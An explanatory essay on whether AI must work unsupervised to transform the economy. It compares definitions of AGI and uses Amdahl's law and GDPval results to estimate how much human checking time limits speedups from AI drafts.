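# Must AI work alone to transform the economy? Autonomous workers and checked assistants as milestones

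## What are the two milestones, and why does the choice between them matter?

People who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence usually pick a milestone, something AI must be able to do, and estimate when AI will reach it. Many pick the point at which AI can do a whole job without help. Critics answer that AI could raise output sharply before then, even if people still have to check its work. Defenders reply that the checking will keep the gains small until AI works alone.

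Suppose an analyst at an investment firm takes five hours to prepare a brief on a company. She reads the accounts, builds a small forecast and writes a recommendation. The firm could instead have an AI find the filings, do the calculations, write the brief and send it to the investment committee without anyone checking it for errors. Or it could have the AI write a draft, which the analyst checks and corrects before anyone relies on it.

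The first milestone is the **autonomous worker**, an AI that completes whole jobs to a usable standard with no person checking or correcting each piece of work. An AI still counts as an autonomous worker if a firm audits one in fifty of its briefs, since firms supervise experienced people in roughly the same way. A similar milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the research group METR defines in *AGI* as AI that can do nearly all work not requiring a body as well as an expert would, even projects that take months. Forecasters also speak of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could take on like a human remote employee, without redesigning the workplace.

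In the second arrangement the AI is a **checked assistant**: the firm uses its output only after a person, or a test that a person trusts, has accepted or corrected it. A program that compares every figure in the brief with the published accounts would count as such a test, but much of a brief can't be checked that way. The University of Hong Kong's *The Verification Shift* (2026) describes the remaining work as checking assumptions and tracing evidence, and points out that it takes experienced staff, because a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it. Reviewers can also miss errors. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing citations that an AI had invented. Opposing counsel caught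 them, not the firm's own reviewers. If an analyst approves drafts without reading them, the AI is in effect an autonomous worker, and the firm doesn't know how good its work is.

The value of a checked assistant depends heavily on checking time, the time a person spends reviewing one piece of AI output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in November 2025 that AI cut the time for financial-analyst tasks by 80%. That would reduce the five-hour brief to one hour. But Anthropic had Claude estimate the times from conversation transcripts, which leave out any checking done after the chat ends. If the analyst spends another hour tracing figures back to the accounts, the job takes two hours and the saving drops to 60%.

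Firms can also choose something in between. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, where a firm picks the level of AI accuracy that minimizes its costs and may find it cheaper to automate part of a task and keep people for the rest. Firms might therefore use an AI as an assistant for years even if it could work alone.

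### Two ways to get the date wrong

A forecaster might date economic transformation by the arrival of autonomous workers. That date would be too late if checked assistants had already transformed the economy, and too early if output didn't rise when autonomous workers arrived.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan allow for both errors in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that because AI is far better at some things than at others, its transformative effects "are likely to be felt long before it is fully humanlike" in every respect. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, sorted American jobs by how much of their work generative AI could do. AI could perform about 1% of jobs entirely, without significant human oversight. In jobs that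 make up more than a quarter of employment, it could do 90 to 99% of the work. A strict milestone that requires AI to do the whole job would miss that quarter. The task ratings date from 2024, and newer models would presumably raise both figures. They also describe what AI could do, which is much more than firms use it for.

That distance is also the source of the opposite error. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no sudden shock from AGI, because electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, and businesses will again need new products, training, reorganization and rules before they benefit. Many economists seem to agree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups of experts to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as a person does them today. This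 goes beyond the autonomous worker, since it includes capable robots. The median economist still forecast annual US growth of only 3.5%, against 2.5% without that assumption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the extra point would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. But the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, so the forecast is for a return to growth within living memory.

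The economists were not very sure of these judgments, which concern a situation with no precedent. Their 80% range for growth in 2050, if AI advances that fast, was 1% to 7% a year. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come. If that is right, even a perfect forecast of when the autonomous worker will arrive would leave much of the disagreement about its economic effects unresolved.

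### How much growth counts as transformation?

A good deal of the dispute comes from the word "transformation", which people use for two very different outcomes.

The first milestone is a **sharp rise in output**, here meaning growth of at least twice the usual rate for about a decade. In the United States, where growth is usually about 2% a year, that would be 4% or more. The second is **explosive growth**, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. That requires growth of more than 30%, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Because output is compared with its earlier peak, a mere recovery from a disaster does not qualify.

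| Yearly growth | An economy of 100 after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% (usual US rate) | 122 | 35 years |
| 4% (sharp rise) | 148 | 18 years |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 1,379 | Under 3 years |

The median economist's 3.5% is a little short of a sharp rise, and even the 7% at the top of the range is far from explosive. Someone who says that checked assistants will transform the economy may be thinking of the middle row of the table while someone who calls this impossible is thinking of the bottom row, so both could be right. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth requires AI that substitutes broadly for human labor and that investment can multiply, whereas raising growth from 2% to 4% requires much less.

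### Output per hour, and output per everything

Most estimates of AI's effect concern productivity, and they use two measures that are easy to confuse. Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is output divided by all inputs combined, including equipment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the two measures with three companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, but with an excavator, so his labor productivity is five times hers. The excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob and Alice spend the same amount to dig the same length of trench, and their total factor productivity is equal. Carlos, with two workers and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. His total factor productivity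 is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules the work better. At the investment firm, the AI and the computers it runs on correspond to the excavator, so briefs per analyst could rise sharply while briefs per dollar barely change.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are comparable only when they use the same measure. Anthropic extended its task estimates to the whole economy and calculated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. The same calculation gives 1.1 points for total factor productivity. The labor productivity figure is larger because it also counts the extra equipment that firms would buy. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, the US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 points to total factor productivity growth. Anthropic's 1.1 points is eleven times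 that, partly because Anthropic assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years.

### A higher level or faster growth

An invention can make an economy bigger without permanently making it grow faster. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing electric light, then growth returned to its old rate, though output per hour stayed higher. The electric dynamo's effect on growth lasted longer because it let manufacturers redesign their factories and led to many further inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues see signs that generative AI resembles the dynamo and the microscope, which would mean a longer boost to growth.

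A one-time gain in output and a lasting increase in growth diverge slowly. A one-time gain of 10% leaves the economy permanently 10% larger than it would have been. Raising yearly growth from 2% to 3% also makes the economy about 10% larger after ten years, but 63% larger after fifty. The gains in Arnon's projection are almost entirely one-time. In it, AI makes the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, but permanently adds less than 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth.

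A level effect can still look like a boom while it lasts. Anthropic's estimate describes a level effect, since it holds the models fixed and spreads their adoption over ten years. Output per hour would end the decade about 20% higher than otherwise, and the extra growth would then stop unless better models had arrived. US labor productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Adding the 1.8 points a year from Anthropic's estimate gives 3.9%, just under the doubling that counts as a sharp rise. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic later cut its estimate by about half to account for how often Claude fails at the tasks people give it. That lowers the total to about 3%, the rate Frey gives for the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Whether 3% counts as a sharp rise depends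 on the baseline, since it is twice the 1.5% rate from 2007 to 2019 but less than one and a half times the long-run average.

### The two positions

The case for the checked assistant starts with output per hour, which rises whenever a job takes fewer human hours, even if it still takes some. If reading and correcting a brief takes a fraction of the time needed to write one, and the same holds across enough of the economy, growth can double while a person still signs every brief. AI that needs checking will exist before AI that does not, so a forecast based on when AI can work alone will predict the change too late.

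The case for the autonomous worker starts from the fixed supply of human hours. If every brief needs an hour of review, an analyst with an eight-hour day can release only eight briefs a day, however fast the AI writes them. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Frey, in Social Europe, calls the cost of review a "verification tax" and notes that it sometimes cancels the gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to economic growth. It argues that "human verification bandwidth" comes to limit growth because the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. On this view, AI will have little effect on national output until firms no longer need human review and can expand simply by buying more computing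 power.

Neither Frey nor Catalini and colleagues would welcome that last step. Someone can believe that checking is the bottleneck and still think that removing it is a bad idea. Frey wants audit trails and clearer professional standards, so that people can check more. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will be tempted to skip the checking, and that recorded output could then rise while hidden errors accumulate.

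The date matters for government budgets because growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits of any variable in the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*. A firm that waits for AI it can leave unsupervised may miss years of cheaper briefs. But if a firm expects that AI soon and stops training junior analysts, it may run out of people who can check the briefs. AI developers have to decide how much to spend on making their systems reliable without supervision and how much on making their output quick to check.

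## How much unassisted work do definitions of AGI require?

Many forecasters call the arrival of AI that works alone "AGI", but people who define AGI disagree about whether it must work alone. The disagreement surfaced in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Bu Shuqing (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Brockman, in an interview recorded before the release, acknowledged that companies would still need guardrails and suitable supervision for such systems. Whether that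 counts against calling Astra an AGI depends on whether the definition requires AI to work alone.

To compare the definitions, suppose an AI can attempt any job that people do at a computer, quickly and cheaply. It gets 80% of jobs right. The other 20% look just as good until someone checks them, and a reviewer can check each job in a tenth of the time a person would take to do it. Checking the investment firm's five-hour brief therefore takes half an hour. If the firm checks a hundred briefs and an analyst redoes the twenty bad ones from scratch, the work takes 150 hours instead of the 500 it would take without the AI. If the firm checks nothing, twenty bad briefs reach the investment committee.

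### OpenAI's definitions and the profit test

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI didn't explain what "highly autonomous" means. It might mean that the AI never needs help, or needs it only occasionally. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several families of AGI definitions and finds that the Charter also doesn't specify the quality of the work, the supervision, the cost or the time. An AI that outperformed people at most work but cost ten times as much might therefore qualify as AGI, though few firms would use it.

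An AI that gets 80% of its work right probably doesn't qualify as AGI. It is hardly "highly autonomous" if a firm has to check everything it produces, and people in most occupations presumably get more than 80% of their work right.

But OpenAI's wording has varied. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and work. The 80% AI might well be smarter than most people, as a brilliant but careless colleague is. Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

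OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI in their contract, because Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the test changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate the full profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, the AI must also outperform people at most commercially valuable work, a requirement much like the Charter's.

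The profit condition allows any amount of supervision. The 80% AI could meet it if enough customers paid for drafts that their own staff then checked. OpenAI could also build an autonomous worker and still miss the profit target because rivals sold the same thing for less. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the clause. By September, Brockman was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

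### The drop-in remote worker

The drop-in remote worker is probably the most concrete picture of an AI that works alone. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes an agent that joins a company, learns the business as a new employee would, messages its colleagues and uses their software. It can work on a big project alone for the equivalent of weeks and finish it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected something like this by about 2027 and thought firms could adopt it unusually fast because they would have to change so little.

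For a firm to change so little, the AI would have to do several things that people in offices do without much thought:

- It learns the job from the documents, messages and conversations that the company already has. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart recruit five minutes into the first day, who has read nothing and met nobody. The same recruit is quite useful after a month.
- It keeps hold of a project for weeks. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of work and millions to several months. In 2024, models went astray or got stuck long before that.
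- It uses a computer as a person would, joining video calls and working in whatever programs the firm has. According to Bu, Brockman considers that Astra has crossed this threshold, so that firms no longer need to build a special connection to each program.
- It knows when to ask for help.
- It makes no more mistakes than an employer would accept from a person.

Aschenbrenner describes learning the job, completing long projects and using a computer as problems for developers to solve. The comparison with an employee also implies that the AI asks for help when it needs to and has an acceptable error rate. The AI that gets 80% of its work right fails on both, because a fifth of its work is wrong and it can't tell which fifth.

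Suppose the AI could tell which twenty briefs it had gotten wrong, and handed them back. The firm could then send out the other eighty unread and give the twenty to an analyst, who would need 100 hours. The AI would still succeed at only 80% of its jobs, but some employers would be happy with a colleague who returns one assignment in five and gets the rest right. An AI's ability to recognize its mistakes may therefore matter as much to an employer as how many it makes.

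Some definitions of AGI require less unassisted work. Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, was 85% sure that a product called Claude Tag met the best definition of AGI, because a company can install it and treat it like a knowledge worker. This definition tests how easily a product fits into a workplace, and a product could pass while making many mistakes.

### How much checking does an employee get?

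If "unassisted" means that nobody checks the AI's work, few human employees work unassisted either. Senior analysts read juniors' briefs, editors read reporters' articles, and auditors go over the accounts. A fairer benchmark allows the AI as much checking as a person in the same job gets and requires its finished work to be at least as good.

Whether an AI meets a definition can depend on how much checking the definition allows. Suppose an AI gets 80% of briefs right. If junior analysts also get one in five wrong, and seniors already spend half an hour checking each junior's brief, the AI meets the ordinary benchmark for a junior analyst. It doesn't meet the benchmark for a senior analyst, whose briefs go straight to the committee. If the definition allows no checking, the AI fails for both jobs.

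An AI junior can meet the ordinary supervision benchmark and still be a checked assistant, because a senior accepts or corrects every brief. A firm could replace all its juniors in this way, and its output would still depend on how many hours its seniors had for reading. As a test of when a firm can expand just by buying more computing power, the benchmark is strict enough only in jobs where nobody reviews each piece of work.

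It also matters whether "no more checking" means per brief or per worker. An analyst who writes a brief every five hours takes a little over six weeks to finish fifty, so a manager who audits one in fifty reads one brief in that time. If an AI writes a thousand briefs a day, the same audit rate gives the manager twenty to read every day. At half an hour each, that takes ten hours, which is more than a full working day, even though the AI gets the same amount of checking per brief as the analyst.

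### Definitions that measure ability

Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat an AI's ability separately from its autonomy. In *Position*, they rate performance on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". Competent AGI, the level they think matches most older ideas of AGI, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. An AI that can do these tasks qualifies even if laws or customs keep firms from using it, and they set no condition on cost.

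A separate scale describes how people use the AI, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become practical only when AI performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. If they are right, AGI in their sense could arrive long before autonomous workers do.

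The 80% AI would be a Competent AGI if the typical skilled adult got no more than 80% of the same jobs right. The need for a reviewer would affect only its autonomy rating. Reliability still matters. Morris and colleagues do not accept that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, because they think a general system must be reliably correct to perform well enough. They hesitate to name the share of tests an AGI must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because people are inconsistent too.

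More recent definitions describe AGI even more in terms of mental ability. A 2025 proposal by thirty-three researchers, which Aguilera Briones summarizes, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. On the proposal's tests, AI did well at tasks that relied on knowledge but very badly at storing long-term memories. A drop-in remote worker would need to store such memories from its first week.

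*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind proposal, recommends testing AI on ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory and reasoning. Each score would be compared with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The paper recommends measuring response speed too, but not as one of the ten. It also warns that such tests are no substitute for trying an AI on the work it will actually do. We can't work out how the 80% AI would score from its success rate at jobs. But one of the ten faculties is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and an AI that can't spot its own failures would probably do poorly on it.

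### Definitions by effect

Some definitions instead set the milestone by AI's effect on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR lists a test from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, under which true AGI would mean world output growing by 10% a year. That is well beyond a sharp rise in output, but only a third of the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

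These definitions don't require any particular level of autonomy, reliability, cost or speed, although all four affect whether the change happens. The 80% AI would qualify if firms and their reviewers produced enough with it. But a forecaster can't use such a definition to work out when the economy will change, because it defines the AI by that change. Someone still has to say first what the AI must be able to do, which reopens the argument about checking.

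| Definition | Autonomy | Reliability | Cost and speed | Does the 80% AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Highly autonomous" | Better than people at most paid work | Open | Probably not |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | No condition | Open | Open | Possibly |
| $100 billion in profits | No condition | Enough for customers to pay | Must be profitable | Yes, if checked work sells well enough |
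| Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner) | Weeks of independent work | What an employer accepts from a person | Open | No, except where people fail as often and get as much review |
| Nearly all non-physical work (METR) | Automates the work, including projects of months | Expert level | Open | No |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Rated separately | At least the median skilled adult | Open | Yes, if that adult does no better |
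| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No condition | Compared with a sample of adults | Speed measured separately | Doubtful, because it misses its own errors |
| Transformative AI, or 10% growth | No condition | No condition | No condition | Only if the change follows |

### Should AGI have to work alone?

One reason to require autonomy is that it shows what the AI can do without a reviewer's help. At the investment firm, all hundred briefs are good after checking and repair, but an analyst wrote twenty of them.

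Requiring autonomy also keeps the AGI label from applying too early to be useful. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language". That is a defensible view of generality, but it puts AGI several years in the past, so it is little help in predicting when an economic boom might happen.

Autonomy also matters to people who worry about AI's dangers. Morris and colleagues associate full autonomy with misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its users didn't intend, and with the concentration of power. Autonomy has long been part of how AGI is described, too. Burnell and colleagues quote an early description, from a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, that includes "autonomous self-control".

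Autonomy is partly a choice people make about how to use a system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats it as something developers can set for a given level of ability. A hospital might require a doctor to sign every prescription, however accurate the AI was. If the definition of AGI depends on actual use, the same system could then qualify in one hospital and not in another. Defining AGI by whether the system could work alone avoids this problem, but testing that requires letting it work unassisted and counting its failures.

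A system can also be autonomous without being very intelligent. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a minimum autonomy score for each level. Software that follows a fixed script, at the bottom of the scale, must score at least 0.95 on its scripted work. An AI agent one level up needs only 0.5, because it takes on less predictable tasks. Some human involvement may also exist because people want it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future in which people continue to set direction and apply judgment as AI improves.

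A strict definition does not count the 350 hours the investment firm saves on every hundred briefs, which is the most important objection to it for economic forecasts. OpenAI seems to have expected gains like these when it made autonomy part of its definition, since the same Charter predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI".

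## How far can AI speed up a person who still checks its work?

An AI that gets a fifth of its briefs wrong still saves the investment firm 350 hours on every hundred briefs. A more accurate AI would save more, but the time analysts spend checking limits the gain. If the AI got every brief right and analysts still spent half an hour checking each one, a hundred briefs would take 50 hours, compared with 500 without AI. That tenfold speedup is the most the firm could get from better drafts.

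Amdahl's law puts a number on this limit. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described it in 1967, for programs that run on several processors at once. If N processors can divide a share p of the work among them, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is 20 if 95% of a task can be divided and 2 if only half can, in two examples from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, teams of one to five AI agents worked on sets of twenty programming subtasks. Extra agents helped most when eighteen of the twenty were independent, and hardly at all when sixteen depended on one another.

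When a person works with AI, the part that extra computing power can't shorten is the person's own share of the job. Suppose a job takes H minutes unaided. With AI, the person spends P minutes giving instructions, L minutes waiting and v minutes checking. Some drafts fail, and repairing them adds r minutes to the average job. Then

speedup = H / (P + L + v + r)

Even a flawless AI, which brings r down to zero, can't speed up the work by more than a factor of H/(P + L + v). The independent researcher Lijo (2026) states Amdahl's law for assisted work this way in *Counting the Bandages*.

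For the five-hour brief, H is 300 minutes and v is 30. Redoing one brief in five from scratch adds an average of 60 minutes, so the speedup is 300/90, or 3.3. If no briefs needed redoing, the speedup would reach its ceiling of 10. These figures leave out the time the analyst spends instructing the AI and waiting for it. If she needs ten minutes to explain what she wants, the ceiling drops to 7.5. Every minute of waiting matters to a client who needs the brief today, but it matters to a firm counting its analysts' hours only if they sit idle.

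### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has measured some of these quantities with a benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one.

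Experts estimated that these 220 tasks take 404 minutes on average, and other professionals reviewed the estimates. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a product. So if an AI produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed it would work about 3.7 times as fast (404/109). GPT-5 took around four and a half minutes per draft, which lowers the maximum speedup to 3.6.

These timings are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, which would raise the ceiling to 5.2. The graders were new to each task and had to justify a choice between products, so a person who had commissioned the work might review it faster. But someone who has to sign the work might check more of it than a grader does. The calculation also assumes that nobody reviews the expert's unaided work. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing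 it, the ceiling would be 4.7.

These speedups are far below the one that made the news when OpenAI announced GDPval. OpenAI said that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark*. It calculated the speedup by dividing the expert's time by the AI's drafting time. OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison covered only the time and price of running the model, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported. An expert who checks every draft would have to review each one in four minutes to work 100 times as fast.

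Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the speedup with review included. In their one-try method, the expert reviews a draft and does the job from scratch if the draft isn't better than the expert's own work would be. GPT-5's drafts were better 39% of the time. The average job therefore takes 4.5 minutes of drafting, 109 minutes of review and 246 minutes of redoing (61% of 404), for a total of 360 minutes and a speedup of 1.12. In the other method, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. That takes 2.6 tries on average, or 291 minutes, for a speedup of 1.39.

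| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Speedup, drafting time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The drafting-only figure fell as the models got better, because better models took longer to draft. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four, but an expert using it would have finished later than one working without AI. Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the job, so an AI can save time only if more than 27% of its drafts are acceptable.

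The estimates for GPT-5 are probably too low. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the instructions after a failed try and would review the next draft faster. The estimates also assume that the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, which is harsh. Lijo replaces that assumption with a range, from failed drafts that take no time to fix to drafts that need a complete redo, and gets a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. In OpenAI's own results, other professionals judged only about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. If a firm redid only the bad or catastrophic drafts, it would redo about 18% of all drafts, and the speedup would be around 2.2.

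### Which parts do better models change?

GDPval scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the experts on 47.6% of tasks. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025 (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting ties in the models' favor.

More recent scores are harder to use because they rank models without showing how many drafts an expert would accept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives ratings on GDPval-AA, a version of the test in which the research company Artificial Analysis has models compete against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a rating of 1,866.

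If an expert would accept 84.9% of drafts, and drafting and review take as long as they did in 2025, the speedup is 2.3 with one try and 3.0 with repeated tries. (Patwardhan and colleagues give the same timings in the version of their paper published at a 2026 conference.) A perfect model would raise the speedup to 3.6. Reducing failures has therefore already produced much of the speedup it can, and larger gains would have to come from the other parts of the formula.

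Waiting time can rise or fall with newer models. In simulations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while its predecessor took 75. But GPT-5 drafted a GDPval product in under five minutes. If a newer model took 40 minutes to draft one, and the expert did nothing while waiting, the ceiling on the speedup would fall to 2.7 times.

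GDPval largely leaves out the work of instructing the AI, because each request already contains everything the AI needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Someone has to supply that context, and the estimates don't include the time that takes. Better models should need less instruction. According to OpenAI, Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions by itself and asks questions when the answer could change the result.

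Accuracy alone does less to reduce checking time, because a reviewer who doesn't know which drafts contain errors has to check them all, and rare errors are no quicker to find.

### Does human effort stay proportional to the size of the job?

If people's time sets the limit, it matters how much of it a bigger job needs. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the AI can handle everything, and then suddenly stops growing. In this model, a task consists of E small decisions. For a fraction ν of them, which Liang calls novel, the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, so that

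human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

where the last three terms in the brackets are the effort per decision. If E doubles, so does human effort. A better AI makes the terms in the brackets smaller, but human effort stops growing with the task only if all four reach zero. At that point one instruction is enough for a task of any size, and Liang finds no stage in between.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

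- The decisions are roughly independent, so one instruction can't settle many of them.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the share of novel ones is constant.
- Checking means inspecting at least some fixed share of the output.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The AI doesn't learn during the task.

Liang calls the proportionality "essentially bookkeeping" because the assumptions more or less contain it. Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found the expected proportionality, but this only confirms the algebra. Liang considers the absence of a middle stage the prediction most likely to be wrong. If an AI learned a person's preferences during a long project, as a new colleague does, the instructions it needs might grow much more slowly than the project.

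Even if Liang is right that effort is proportional to size, the number in the brackets matters a great deal. Suppose AI cuts it to a hundredth. A project that used to take 100 hours of human work now takes one, and a project twice as large takes two. Output still depends on the number of people because effort is still proportional to size, but each project needs 99% less human work. Removing the last hour from the first project would save only 1% of the original 100 hours. Liang accepts much of this, calling even a tenfold reduction "enormous by any historical standard".

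Liang's calculation for teams also shows how much a smaller speedup can help. Without AI, a certain large project gets done fastest with 100 people, who need 100 units of time. With AI that cuts the direct human effort to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people and needs 55 units. The time to finish falls by less than half because people have to fit together much more output, but total human time falls from 10,000 units to about 1,000.

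The sudden disappearance of human effort would probably look gradual across a whole economy, because jobs vary in length and short ones would stop needing human checks years before long ones. Liang considers an AI that works in steps, with a person checking often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. The person has to check every 4 steps if the AI gets 95% of steps right, every 22 steps at 99%, and every 223 at 99.9%. A job of 1,000 steps therefore needs 250 checks at 95% accuracy, about 45 at 99%, and 4 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, a job of 200 steps needs no checks along the way.

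### Ways around the ceiling

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people who get a bigger computer usually run bigger problems on it. If the part that can't be divided takes up a share s of the running time on the big computer, then

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × N

With twenty processors and s at 10%, the computer does 18 times as much work as a single processor could do in the same time. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 6.9 for a fixed job when 10% of the original work can't be divided.

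People seem to be giving AI more to do. Newsroom America reported in December 2026 that, by OpenAI's count, weekly requests to its leading models per active business user had risen 3.5 times between April and November. But more requests don't necessarily mean more finished work. Gustafson's arithmetic also holds only if the human part stays the same size while the job grows. An analyst can ask for a comparison with thirty competitors almost as quickly as with three, but checking thirty comparisons takes her much longer.

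She could check just one brief in ten, which would cut average checking time from 30 minutes to 3 per brief. She would learn how often the AI is wrong, but the errors in the unread briefs would remain. With the AI that gets 80% right, she would catch about two bad briefs in every hundred and send out the other eighteen.

So the firm needs to know when errors are rare enough to stop reading everything. Lijo gives an example in which a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that slips through loses the firm ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that an AI is below that level, a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At half an hour each, that is 176 hours of work, which the firm gets back by not checking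 the next 352 briefs. It would have to repeat the test for a new type of brief, and probably for a new model too.

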